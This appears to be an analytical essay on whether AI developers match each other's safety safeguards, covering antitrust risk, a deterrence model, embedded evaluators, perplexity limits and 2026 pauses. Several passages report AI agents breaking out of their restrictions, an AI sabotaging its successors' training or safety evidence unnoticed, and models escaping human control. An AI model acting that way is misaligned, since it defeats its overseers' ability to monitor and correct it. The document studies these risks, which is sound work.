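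Clauses that companies adopt separately probably don't meet that test. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) cites the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* for the point that tacit coordination does not violate section 1. The FTC's defeat in the Ethyl case also suggests that independently adopted clauses are hard to challenge under the FTC Act.

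Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until they had made those models safe enough. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to pausing.

| How developers commit to pause | Risk under section 1, according to Felstead |
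|---|---|
| **Each decides for itself, under public pressure** | Little, because there is no agreement |
| **They sign a contract with one another** | Considerable; a court might condemn it without hearing the reasons |
| **Each signs a contract with the same outside auditor** | In between; one developer's failed test still holds back the others |
| **A law requires it** | None |

Anthropic's promises to match up belong in the first row, because Anthropic can carry them out without anyone else's consent. A pledge in OpenAI's charter is harder to place. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI has promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. Felstead thinks that acceptance could turn the pledge into an agreement to restrict output.

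The closer developers came to the model's full matching, the greater their legal risk would be. They would want advance notice of changes, a way to verify them and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out in his 2026 article that the features that make a pause effective would also prove that an agreement exists. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to admit outside evaluators may partly avoid this problem. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that a company can take this step without coordinating with its competitors.

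On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. The case raises the question of how much parallel public statements can prove.

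Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The proposal was Amodei's September essay calling for slower development, and the acceptance was Altman's response. Amodei had written that some discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

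If a court accepted that reasoning, conditional safety promises would look legally riskier. A developer's promise to delay if its competitors do resembles an open offer, and a competitor's similar promise could resemble an acceptance. But companies often respond to each other in public without agreeing to anything, and *Twombly* makes it hard to sue over parallel conduct alone.

The stronger part of the complaint concerns direct contact. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Discussing safety falls well short of agreeing to slow down, and Lehane said the companies needed no waiver to discuss it. Still, these talks are much stronger evidence of an agreement than the safety frameworks that developers wrote separately in 2024 and 2025. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't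 Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that by late October the parties were arguing over whether SpaceXAI could split off its part of the case and take it to arbitration.

If a court did find an agreement, the developers would have trouble defending it on grounds of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In the model's terms, a judge might have to count the delays to customers but ignore the protection of outsiders, which is the main reason the public would want the agreement.

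Felstead sees some room for a different result because the risks from advanced AI are unusually severe. Holland & Knight advises companies to agree on as little as possible. A court would look very differently at companies that jointly fund safety research but decide separately when to release their models than at companies that collectively slow down.

Existing exceptions offer limited help. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research ventures against their harms, and participants can limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. Felstead therefore suggests amending it to cover temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. The agencies also said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information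 about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement may not cover the pace of AI development or the timing of releases.

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, while Amodei has publicly called for a narrow waiver. Lawmakers and some smaller companies worry that even a narrow waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

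Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. Just Security reports that, because of this uncertainty, in-house lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security risks.

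European law may reach further. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU officials can pursue companies for concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. The officials were talking about pricing algorithms, so it is uncertain how they would treat parallel safety clauses. Developers that exchanged details of their safeguards and release plans would face more legal risk than those that only published their policies.

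A legal requirement would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. It could also require safeguards above the level developers jointly prefer, which matching can't sustain. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, but in June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass any.

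## Whether a cut in safeguards would be seen and answered in time

In the illustrative model, full matching kept both developers at a safeguard level of 0.2 because each was certain that the other would see any cut and match it at once. Real developers may learn of a rival's cut late or never, or may match only part of it. The unanswered share, x, is the fraction of a cut's competitive advantage that rivals' matching does not remove.

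Let q be the chance that rivals detect the cut, d the fraction of the race that passes before they answer, and m the fraction of the cut that they match. Then:

x = 1 − q(1 − d)m

Suppose rivals have an 80 percent chance of detecting a cut, take a quarter of the race to answer it, and then match it in full. Their matching removes 0.8 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.6, of the advantage, so the unanswered share is 0.4.

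That is enough for a developer to gain from small cuts. In the earlier example, a developer that cuts from 0.2 to 0.19 can now expect 40 percent of the 0.0145 gain and 60 percent of the 0.0005 loss, a net gain of 0.0055. It would still gain if x were only 0.04.

Safeguards therefore fall below 0.2, though not all the way to the 0.05 that developers would choose without matching. Keeping one more unit of safeguards gives a developer h in protection. It also preserves (1 − x)h of protection from the rival, which the rival's matching would otherwise remove, and costs xr in lost business. The developer stops where the sum of these equals the cost of the last unit, which is k times the level. The highest level that matching can hold is:

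[2h − x(h + r)]/k

or zero if that is negative. With h at 1, r at 0.5 and k at 10, as before, an unanswered share of 0.4 lowers the level from 0.2 to 0.14.

The business lost to a less careful rival now matters a great deal, although it had no effect under full matching. The table shows the level for three values of r, the largest of which represents a market where the leader gains a lot.

| Unanswered share | r = 0.5 | r = 3 | r = 9 |
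|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **0.1** | 0.185 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| **0.2** | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0 |
| **0.4** | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |
| **1 (no matching)** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 9, matching stops working entirely once a fifth of the advantage goes unanswered.

Because q, 1 − d and m are multiplied together, a high value for one can't make up for a low value for another. If rivals match a cut instantly and in full but have only a one-in-five chance of detecting it, x is 0.8 and the level is 0.08 even with r at 0.5. Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers, but there is some evidence about each.

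### Seeing the cut

A shop has to show its price to sell anything, and shoppers save money by reporting a rival's lower price. A few safeguards are nearly as visible. If a released model stopped refusing dangerous questions about biology, anyone with an account could find out, including the developer's competitors.

Most other safeguards are hidden from customers, who can't tell how thoroughly a developer tested a model, how well it guards the weights or what its staff do with unreleased models. Customers also have no refund to claim, so even one who noticed a cut would have little reason to report it to a competitor.

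OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused some staff's access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It then developed new tests. Competitors know about the pause because OpenAI published this account in July. If OpenAI had left the model running, they would probably have heard nothing about it.

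*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Skipping the wait once would give Anthropic a two-week head start, and its products would look the same to outsiders.

Most of the matching-down clauses apply only if a developer that suspects a cut can establish both that the rival's model is dangerous enough and that its safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can do either reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had worked out whether the model needed them, even though it could test its own model however it liked. Developers also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone a competitor's, and two quite different techniques may protect equally well.

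OpenAI requires itself to rigorously confirm a cut in safeguards before responding to it. This is a sensible precaution against acting on a rumor, but it means that OpenAI would not respond to a cut it only suspected.

Deterrence also weakens when developers underrate their rivals' safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that bias and competitive pressure may lead them to do this. If rivals are likely to think a developer careless whatever it does, the developer has less to lose by being careless.

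### What the embedded evaluators can see

Independent evaluators working inside each company could make cuts in safeguards much easier to detect. Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit such evaluators, and their promises also test whether companies will match each other's increases in safeguards.

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). About nine weeks later, on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms below come from OpenAI, the assessors and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

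| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; free to talk only to pre-approved staff |
| **METR** | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
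| **Transluce** | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's assessors can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual assessors and choose which staff they meet.

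Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had promised much more. He may not be neutral, but the published terms support his account.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The agreements give assessors some protection as well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights for the public as well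 as the company.

OpenAI partly matched Anthropic after nine weeks, but it isn't clear how much of this was a response to Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. OpenAI was also under pressure over its security incidents and might have admitted some assessors whatever Anthropic did.

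The pilots should make some cuts easier to detect. Apollo will look at monitoring systems and the behavior those systems have flagged, so it might notice if OpenAI had stopped watching for something important. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a competitor deciding whether to match would most want to know. OpenAI could also make a cut after a pilot ended. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but there would still be gaps between assessments.

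Even with more access, outside evaluators might miss a cut in safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident. These researchers already knew which incident they were investigating, while an evaluator looking for an unannounced cut would not know where to start.

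### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Developers might find it easier to compare a single number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for one that OpenAI already uses to follow its own progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text or code. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity.

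The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Crossing a limit too early would be like undercutting a competitor's price, and a reliable shared score would expose it much as a posted price exposes a price cut. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a first limit or a date.

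But the scores are hard to compare across companies, as Pachocki acknowledges. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers them not directly comparable. Developers train their models on different mixtures of data and test them on different datasets. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which competitors can't use to test their models. A few hundredths seem to separate models with very different abilities, so only a precise comparison would be useful.

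Pachocki thinks developers could find ways to compare their models if they made transparency a goal, according to Mint's *Explained*. Scoring models per character instead of per token would remove one source of difference, because companies split text into tokens differently. An outside body could also give every model the same secret test. Without such methods, competitors have to rely on each other's claims. Infocom, a Greek technology magazine, relays a TechCrunch report that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures.

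Perplexity also does not measure progress made after the first stage of training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, makes the model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Perplexity scores would not have shown most of OpenAI's progress in those years, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still get far ahead of its competitors. This is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

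More fundamentally, perplexity measures a model's capabilities, not its safeguards. It could help a developer judge whether a rival's model had become dangerous, but not whether the rival protected it properly. Information about capabilities alone can even make a disaster more likely, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Pachocki accepts that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify this.

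By publishing its metrics, OpenAI also invited other developers to match it. Their scores were not available when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported on the proposal, and on November 30, eight days after Pachocki's post, Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. After only eight days, it is too soon to conclude that they have refused. But OpenAI has given up some secrecy without knowing whether it will get anything in return, which is the first mover's problem that a promise to match up is supposed to solve.

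### Answering before the advantage is secure

Suppose a developer's rivals need three months to discover a cut and another month to answer it. In a 16-month race, this four-month delay makes d 0.25, as in the first example. If the race lasts only eight months, d doubles to 0.5. The unanswered share rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and with r at 0.5, the highest level falls from 0.14 to 0.11.

The formula assumes that the competitive advantage ends when rivals answer, as in Salop's example. But an AI developer that releases a model first may keep many of the customers it wins. If half of its advantage lasts through the remaining 12 months of the 16-month race, the unanswered share of the business advantage rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The share for protection stays at 0.4, because the rival's weaker safeguards still expose the developer to more risk after the rival has answered. The highest level is then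 0.125.

An early lead might even grow. Pachocki warns that AI could bring a surge of fundamental advances in training "as soon as 2027". A developer that reached those advances first by skipping precautions could use its model to build the next one sooner, and competitors who cut their safeguards a few months later might not catch up. Then d would be close to 1 even if they responded fairly quickly.

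Some cuts can't be matched in time. A developer that skips a six-week test releases its model six weeks earlier, and a rival that has just finished the same test can only skip the next one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By skipping the test, a developer could gain a large part of a typical lead.

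### Two pauses in the autumn

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their most advanced work in the autumn of 2026. If developers respond to each other's safeguards, these pauses should show some sign of it.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause had hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters, an Indian business magazine. Infocom reports that they gave the pause as an example of a decision OpenAI had to make without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. By their account, then, OpenAI was not matching another developer's safeguards or relying on others to match its own.

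Anthropic's delay began in November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own higher standard and didn't present it as a response to OpenAI. A company might not want to admit following a competitor, particularly when a lawsuit accuses both of illegally agreeing to slow down. But Anthropic acted weeks after OpenAI and stopped a different stage of training, which doesn't suggest matching either.

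Gangwar reported that Anthropic wanted other companies to delay too, and asked whether any would. OpenAI published its proposal for common limits within hours of Amodei's essay, but a company gives up far less by proposing limits than by delaying a model.

Both companies made a sacrifice by pausing, with no promise that anyone would join them. OpenAI had the stronger reasons to pause regardless of its competitors, since its agents had repeatedly broken out of their restrictions. In the model, a developer in this position has a high h, because another disaster would harm it greatly whatever its competitors did. A high h would explain both pauses without any matching.

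The pauses also show how little outsiders can observe. Anthropic could have begun training in November with weaker security, and competitors might not have known. More than two months after OpenAI's pause began, TechCrunch had to ask the company whether it was still in effect. A competitor that wanted to match either pause day by day would have needed much better information.

### Answering in part, or not at all

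Because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than any rival it matches, its m would always be below 1. If a rival cut its safeguards from 80 to 50 on the earlier scale and OpenAI went from 80 to 51, m would be 0.97. If OpenAI stopped at 65, m would be 0.5. With q at 0.8 and d at 0.25, the unanswered share would be 0.42 in the first case and the highest level would be 0.137. In the second case, the unanswered share would be 0.7 and the highest level would be 0.095.

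A fixed gap would have a different effect. Suppose OpenAI always stayed at least five points above its rival. If the rival cut from 80 to 76, OpenAI could not match the cut, because it would have to be at 81 or higher. OpenAI could match only the part of a cut beyond the first five points. Hassle costs protect small price cuts from being matched in much the same way. Small cuts in safeguards are also the hardest to detect, so a developer that made them gradually would be unlikely to meet any response.

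The formula has no separate term for a developer's freedom to decide, but the chance that it chooses to match can be included as a fourth factor, multiplied by the other three. If a developer's policy says it "could" match and a rival thinks there is an even chance that it will, the share that matching removes falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The unanswered share rises to 0.7 and the highest level falls to 0.095, as if the developer had promised to match only half the cut.

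The policy's wording would matter less if a developer were certain to lose by keeping its safeguards after a rival cut its own. In the model, a developer that takes its rival's safeguards as given profits most at a level of 0.05, so the rival might expect it to match a cut however the policy is worded. But real developers have reasons to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that cutting them could damage public trust. It could also increase legal liability, because a company that had recognized a risk and protected against it could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

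Competitors will judge these reasons partly by what a developer has done before. Anthropic has just delayed a model to meet higher standards, though nothing required it to. A competitor thinking of cutting its safeguards would reasonably conclude that Anthropic might not cut its own, and so expect to keep more of the advantage.

### Developers who would accept a match

Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it, and ask every leading developer to make the same commitment. A developer that means this will want strong safeguards everywhere, and has much to fear from rivals matching any cut it makes. The threat of matching deters a developer less if it thinks a disaster is unlikely or expects others to suffer most of the harm.

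Suppose one developer's h is 0.2 instead of 1, with everything else as in the original example. Its best common level is then 0.04. If it cuts from 0.2 to 0.04 and its rival immediately makes the same cut, the developer's payoff rises from −0.12 to 0.008. It would make this cut even if x were zero, so better detection and faster answers would not stop it.

Developers of open-weight models may be in a similar position for another reason. They cannot monitor a model's use or enforce restrictions after releasing it, so they have already given up many of the safeguards that a match would put at risk. Hindustan Times asks whether these developers would accept a perplexity limit. If they refused, competitors could lower their own safeguards in response, but the released models would already be out of anyone's control.

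## What happens when a cut in safeguards is matched

A company has to carry out a threat to match only if the threat fails to deter a rival's cut. The public then gains from a matched price cut but loses from a matched cut in safeguards.

Suppose one of the two sellers with identical products cuts its price from $60 to $50 despite the threat of matching, and the other matches it. Each seller's profit falls from $800 to $750, so together they lose $100. Buyers gain $450. They save $10 on each of the 40 units they were already buying, and gain another $50 from the ten extra units they buy at the lower price.

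In the illustrative model of safeguards, each unit of either developer's safeguards gives outsiders protection worth 6. If one developer cuts from 0.2 to 0.05, outsiders lose 0.9. If the other developer matches the cut, outsiders lose 1.8 in total, even though they had no part in the first cut.

A developer that matches cuts is therefore riskier for outsiders than one that would stay at 0.2 whatever its rival did. Each cut that still happens harms them twice as much, so they are better off only if the threat of matching prevents more than half of the cuts that the rival would otherwise make. If there are six developers and all of them match, outsiders lose 5.4 instead of 0.9 from a cut, and the threat has to prevent more than five cuts in six. Preventing that many is hard when rivals may not notice a cut or may respond late.

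### Harm that remains after safeguards return

A seller can put its price back up to $60 the next morning. A developer can turn its filters back on and rehire its security staff, but it can't take back model weights once they've been published or stolen. Suppose it relaxes its security for three months to match a rival, and a thief copies its model in the second month. Restoring security in the fourth month will protect its later models but not the stolen one.

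Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a less visible kind of permanent damage. An AI system that a company relies on heavily could sabotage its work in a way that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For example, it might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody noticed. A developer that cut its internal monitoring to keep up with a rival might therefore restore it a few months later and never learn of sabotage that happened in between.

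Sellers can end a price war by returning to the high price, whereas the harm from matching a cut in safeguards can be permanent. Permanent harm makes the threat to match more frightening, but it also gives the developer making the threat more reason not to carry it out.

A developer could limit the damage by matching only cuts it can reverse. It might, for instance, shorten the waiting period before release but not weaken the security of its weights. Even then, a dangerous model released a month early can do harm in that month.

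### Would rivals believe the threat?

DuPont matches Ethyl's price cut because matching raises its profit from −10 to 70, so Ethyl can predict the match without knowing DuPont's values. A developer's response to a rival's cut in safeguards is harder to predict because it depends on how much the developer cares about people outside the industry.

In the model, a developer that considers only its own payoff will cut its safeguards to 0.05 if its rival does. Suppose instead that it values each unit of outsiders' protection at a quarter of what it is worth to them. Its best level is then 0.2 even if its rival stays at 0.05, and matching the rival at 0.05 would make it worse off by 0.1125. A rival that knows this can cut its safeguards without expecting the developer to match the cut.

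So the threat to match a cut is most believable from a developer that cares little about outsiders, and such a developer is also the most likely to cut its safeguards without provocation. A shop makes its threat to match prices credible by giving its customers a contract. It is hard to imagine a developer signing a contract that required it to weaken its protections against biological weapons, or a customer going to court to enforce one.

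OpenAI's recent conduct would not lead a rival to expect it to match a cut in safeguards. In August, Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements were slowing releases. After its September pause hurt it, the company asked for common standards (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026) and did not threaten to become less careful itself.

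However, these decisions followed OpenAI's own security failures, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do if a careless rival started taking most of its customers.

A developer that cares about safety might still match a cut if it believed falling behind would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic has made roughly this argument. The developer's threat to match would then be believable, provided rivals thought it held that view and would act on it.

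### The argument that a match adds little risk

If OpenAI and Anthropic are right that matching a careless rival adds little risk, outsiders have less to fear from a failed threat.

Misuse is the clearest example of this reasoning. Suppose a terrorist wants help making a biological weapon, and a rival's model will provide it. If OpenAI's model refuses, the terrorist will use the rival's, so the refusal achieves nothing.

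Williams and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reason this way in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, another laboratory doing so may add relatively little risk, while work on a new pathogen would create a new risk. But unlike AI developers, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

Williams and colleagues argue that at least three things must be true for a match to leave the risk of misuse unchanged, even when the two models are equally capable.

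- Bad actors know about the riskier model. They may not, since information about its dangerous capabilities may not be public. They might instead try a better-known model, whose safeguards would then still matter.

- They can switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues think this is probably true in most cases, but moving from a commercial service to an open-weight model can take computing power and technical skill.

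- They gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because different models may have strengths that complement each other.

Suppose 100 people would misuse a developer's model if its safeguards were weaker. Twenty of them don't know that a rival's model would help them, and another 15 know but can't get it to work. The developer's safeguards are therefore stopping 35 people, and matching the rival's weaker safeguards would remove that protection.

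The other 65 might benefit from a match too. Suppose an attack has two steps. The rival's model gives them an 80 percent chance of completing the first and a 10 percent chance of completing the second, while the developer's model reverses those chances. Either model alone gives them an 8 percent chance of completing both steps, but using the better model for each step raises that to 64 percent.

These numbers are invented, and Williams and colleagues don't estimate how often each condition fails. The developers' argument may be nearly right when a rival's model is famous, free and better at everything, but it is much weaker when the model is obscure. By keeping its promise to announce an adjustment, OpenAI could even make an obscure model better known, because people would learn that another developer had a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

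### Risks that grow with every match

The argument works less well for accidents, because a user who gets harmful advice from one model would not otherwise have looked for it elsewhere. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice, help with a suicide attempt and the mental health problems sometimes called "AI psychosis". A second developer that weakens its safeguards exposes more people to these risks.

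Suppose one developer has 90 million users and its rival has 10 million. With strong safeguards, there is one serious accident a year for every 10 million users, and with weak safeguards there is one for every million.

| Safeguards | Serious accidents a year |
|---|---|
| **Both developers strong** | 10 |
| **Only the rival weak** | 19 |
| **Both developers weak** | 100 |

The rival's cut causes nine extra accidents, and the larger developer's match causes 81. Most accidents of this kind fall outside the severe harms that the developers' clauses cover, so the example doesn't show that a clause would permit such a match. But severe accidents could also become more frequent as more people used poorly protected models.

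Loss of control is closer to the kind of risk the clauses address. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent (1 − 0.99²). With six such models, it is 5.85 percent. The sixth model adds about 0.95 percentage points, almost as much as the first, so a developer can't dismiss the risk from its own model on the grounds that five others are already dangerous.

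To see how much of the danger would come from matching, suppose for comparison that strong safeguards reduce each model's chance of escaping control to 0.1 percent.

| Six developers' safeguards | Chance that at least one model escapes control |
|---|---|
| **All strong** | 0.60% |
| **One weak, five strong** | 1.49% |
| **All weak** | 5.85% |

The first developer's cut adds about 0.9 percentage points. The five matches add nearly 4.4.

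The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. If all six shared a flaw that would make them fail in the same circumstances, six models might be hardly more dangerous than one. But Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped models could make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, or whether 1 percent is close to right.

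### A sudden fall and a slow one

Williams and colleagues describe two ways these clauses could lower standards across the industry. One is a "race to the bottom", in which a developer abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible developer effectively sets the standard for everyone.

A developer can start a race to weaker safeguards without trying to undercut anyone. Meta, for example, considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues note that this may lead it to accept lighter safeguards. Other developers that compare their own risks with those of Meta's models could then treat Meta's lighter safeguards as a reason to lower their own.

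The slower process, called the "boiling frog", can begin with small cuts. Each developer reasonably judges that its own cut adds little to the total risk. Suppose developers treat anything up to 0.1 percentage points of added risk as negligible. If six of them each add that much every three months, the total risk rises by about 2.4 percentage points in a year, though no single decision seemed important.

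The developers' wording makes this possible. OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" increase in risk and Anthropic's old one referred to a "small" increase, but Williams and colleagues found no explanation of how companies would measure either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that comparisons of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

A threat to match cuts might discourage a developer from suddenly abandoning an important safeguard, since the developer can expect rivals to notice. It would do little to prevent a gradual decline, because small cuts are easy to miss, and if rivals do notice one and match it, their own small cuts add to the decline.

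Standards can also fall because companies copy each other's policies. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that because Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, some will feel excused in weakening their own commitments without adding anything like its new Risk Reports. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it rewrote the policy. A company that drops the same commitment could therefore still end up with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's.

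### Liability for a withdrawn safeguard

A developer that cuts a safeguard to match a competitor may have to defend the decision in court. It could hardly call a risk unforeseeable after protecting against it, but it might argue that the harm would have happened anyway because the competitor's model was just as dangerous. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without working at its mine. If courts accepted that defense, none of the operators would be liable for an illness they had caused together, so courts in some jurisdictions hold each of them responsible.

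The comparison could apply if someone used several models to make sexual images of a person without their consent, since each model would have contributed to the same injury. It fits less well if an attacker used only one developer's model but could have used another's. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and the rules vary by jurisdiction.

The risk of liability discourages the first cut as well as the match, and it does so without adding to the danger for outsiders.

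Liability can also have the unwelcome effect of discouraging openness. If OpenAI announced that it was lowering a safeguard because of a rival, future plaintiffs would have a dated admission that it knew about the risk. A company worried about this might prefer to weaken the safeguard quietly.

### The case for matching down

The best reason to let developers match a rival's cut in safeguards is that refusing to match it may leave the least careful developer in the lead. Anthropic's current policy describes this situation as one that had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

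The accident example shows how refusing to match a cut in safeguards could backfire. When only the rival has weak safeguards, there are 19 accidents a year. But if strict safeguards make the larger developer's product slower or less useful, some of its 90 million users may move to the rival. If 60 million do, there are 73 accidents a year, because 70 million people now use the less safe model.

Suppose the larger developer can keep all its users by lowering its safeguards part of the way, to three accidents for every 10 million users. The total is then 37 accidents rather than 73. With these numbers, a partial cut is better than holding firm if more than 20 million users would otherwise leave. A full match, with 100 accidents, is worse than holding firm unless every user would leave, in which case the two are equally bad.

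This supports OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it matches, even though a partial match is a weaker deterrent.

The argument depends on how many users would leave, and a developer has a financial incentive to estimate high. The argument also leaves out what refusing to match might achieve. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risks while justifying a release would have the same effect.

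Another advantage of a written clause such as OpenAI's is that it requires the company to announce any adjustment. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a company is going to lower its safeguards under competitive pressure anyway, the public is better off knowing, because regulators can then respond and customers can leave.

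But being open may expose the company to criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as the company published it, before any adjustment had been made.

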